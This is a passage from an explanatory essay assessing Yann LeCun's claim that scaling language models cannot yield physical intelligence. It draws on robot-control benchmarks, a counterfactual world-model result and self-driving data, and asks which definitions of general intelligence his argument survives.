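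In a November paper, LeCun and two co-authors ask where a boat pushed off course by an unknown current would have ended up in the same current on a different heading. According to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), they proved that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't answer this by itself, whatever its size or amount of data. Their fix combines the outcome that occurred with the model's predictions for both headings. In four physics simulators, it raised R² from 0.38–0.46 to 0.86–0.96 without retraining. More video would not have closed that gap, so the proof limits LeCun's approach as well as his rivals'.

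LeCun said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are "on a good path" to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### Turning sights and movements into tokens

Defenders of scaling reply that a transformer works the same way whatever its tokens represent. A robot arm's movement is typically described by seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. A developer can round each number to one of, say, 256 values and make each value a token. A model trained on camera images, instructions and such movements is called a vision-language-action model.

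NVIDIA runs a leaderboard, RoboLab-120, that tests robot systems on simulated tabletop tasks. It reports that the ranking agrees well with one based on real robots. These are some of the results as of early December 2026:

| System | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action | 49.2% | 32.4% |
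| Praxis-1 | Predicts video and actions together | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| π0-FAST | Vision-language-action, compressed action tokens | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| π0 | Vision-language-action, continuous actions | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| paligemma-binning | Vision-language-action, rounded action tokens | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Simply rounding movements into tokens does worst, as LeCun might expect. But π0-FAST, which compresses a sequence of movements before turning it into tokens, does three times as well as the related model π0, which outputs continuous movements. So the problem seems to be crude tokenization rather than the use of tokens at all.

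The two language-model agents at the top are harder to interpret. AMP1 also received depth images, which most of the others did not, and an agent can rely on ready-made software for perception and movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic in which general-purpose language models controlled several simulated robots and a real four-legged one, shows how much such software matters. When the models steered an arm themselves in a simulated kitchen, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of tasks. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained vision-language-action model. Even the best supervisors did slightly worse overall than that model did alone, but the strongest ones helped on tasks it couldn't do by itself.

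No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. The models were also too slow to control a legged robot's joints in real time, which takes about 83 decisions a second. They made one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated each decision. Each generation of these models, all from before autumn 2026, had improved on the last, but better reasoning won't close a speed gap of more than a hundredfold.

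Language models can also build the controllers they lack. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's success at writing code to stack cubes from 4 to 44 percent in simulation, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, and the same model reached 76 percent on a real arm. In *ENPIRE*, an Nvidia project from June 2026, coding agents ran experiments on real robots, read the logs, consulted the research literature and rewrote the training code. They developed controllers that succeeded 99 percent of the time on difficult tasks requiring dexterity. The skill ended up in a separate network, but an agent built on a language model did the engineering, so a model's lack of physical experience may be less of a handicap than LeCun suggests.

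General skill is much further away. LiberAI asked GPT-6 to propose 60 tasks and tested its robot model Liber-0 on them without any robot demonstrations of those tasks. Most ten-year-olds would do much better than Liber-0, which succeeded in 63.5 percent of attempts at picking things up and putting them down, 34 percent of attempts at other handling tasks, and 10.5 percent of attempts at long or difficult tasks.

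LeCun said in September that developers of self-driving cars have billions of hours of driving recordings, with the drivers' actions attached, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He said the cars closest to driving themselves within set limits depend on a lot of hand engineering, including explicit models of the world. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. A Florida teenager needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, or perhaps 1,500 miles, which is less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Many of Waymo's miles were ordinary service rather than training, and the teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving. The comparison is still strong evidence of poor sample efficiency, but it is weaker evidence about scaling language models, because Waymo's system isn't one.

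### When physical skill counts

If general intelligence includes physical skill, then no system has it as of late 2026, and a model trained only on text could not acquire it unaided. The strict reading of the scaling claim would then hold only if pretraining also covered video and movements. The same-architecture reading is more plausible, since transformers can learn from both, but their success rates on unfamiliar tasks are still low.

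LeCun's argument is much harder to defend under definitions that leave out physical work, such as Morris's, because he would have to show that thinking about things that aren't physical also depends on physical experience. Mathematics is the clearest counterexample, because models that learned mainly from text and from reinforcement learning on checkable problems have proved major theorems. He also told the Brown audience that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions. That seems wrong about software, where an agent that works on a program for hours has to anticipate what each change will do.

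His case is stronger for office work that depends on physical knowledge, such as designing a machine part that a mechanic can reach with a spanner. Manuals contain some of that knowledge, but probably not all of it. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse language models do on such work than on similarly difficult office work that doesn't involve physical objects. That comparison would test his claim better than counting bytes.
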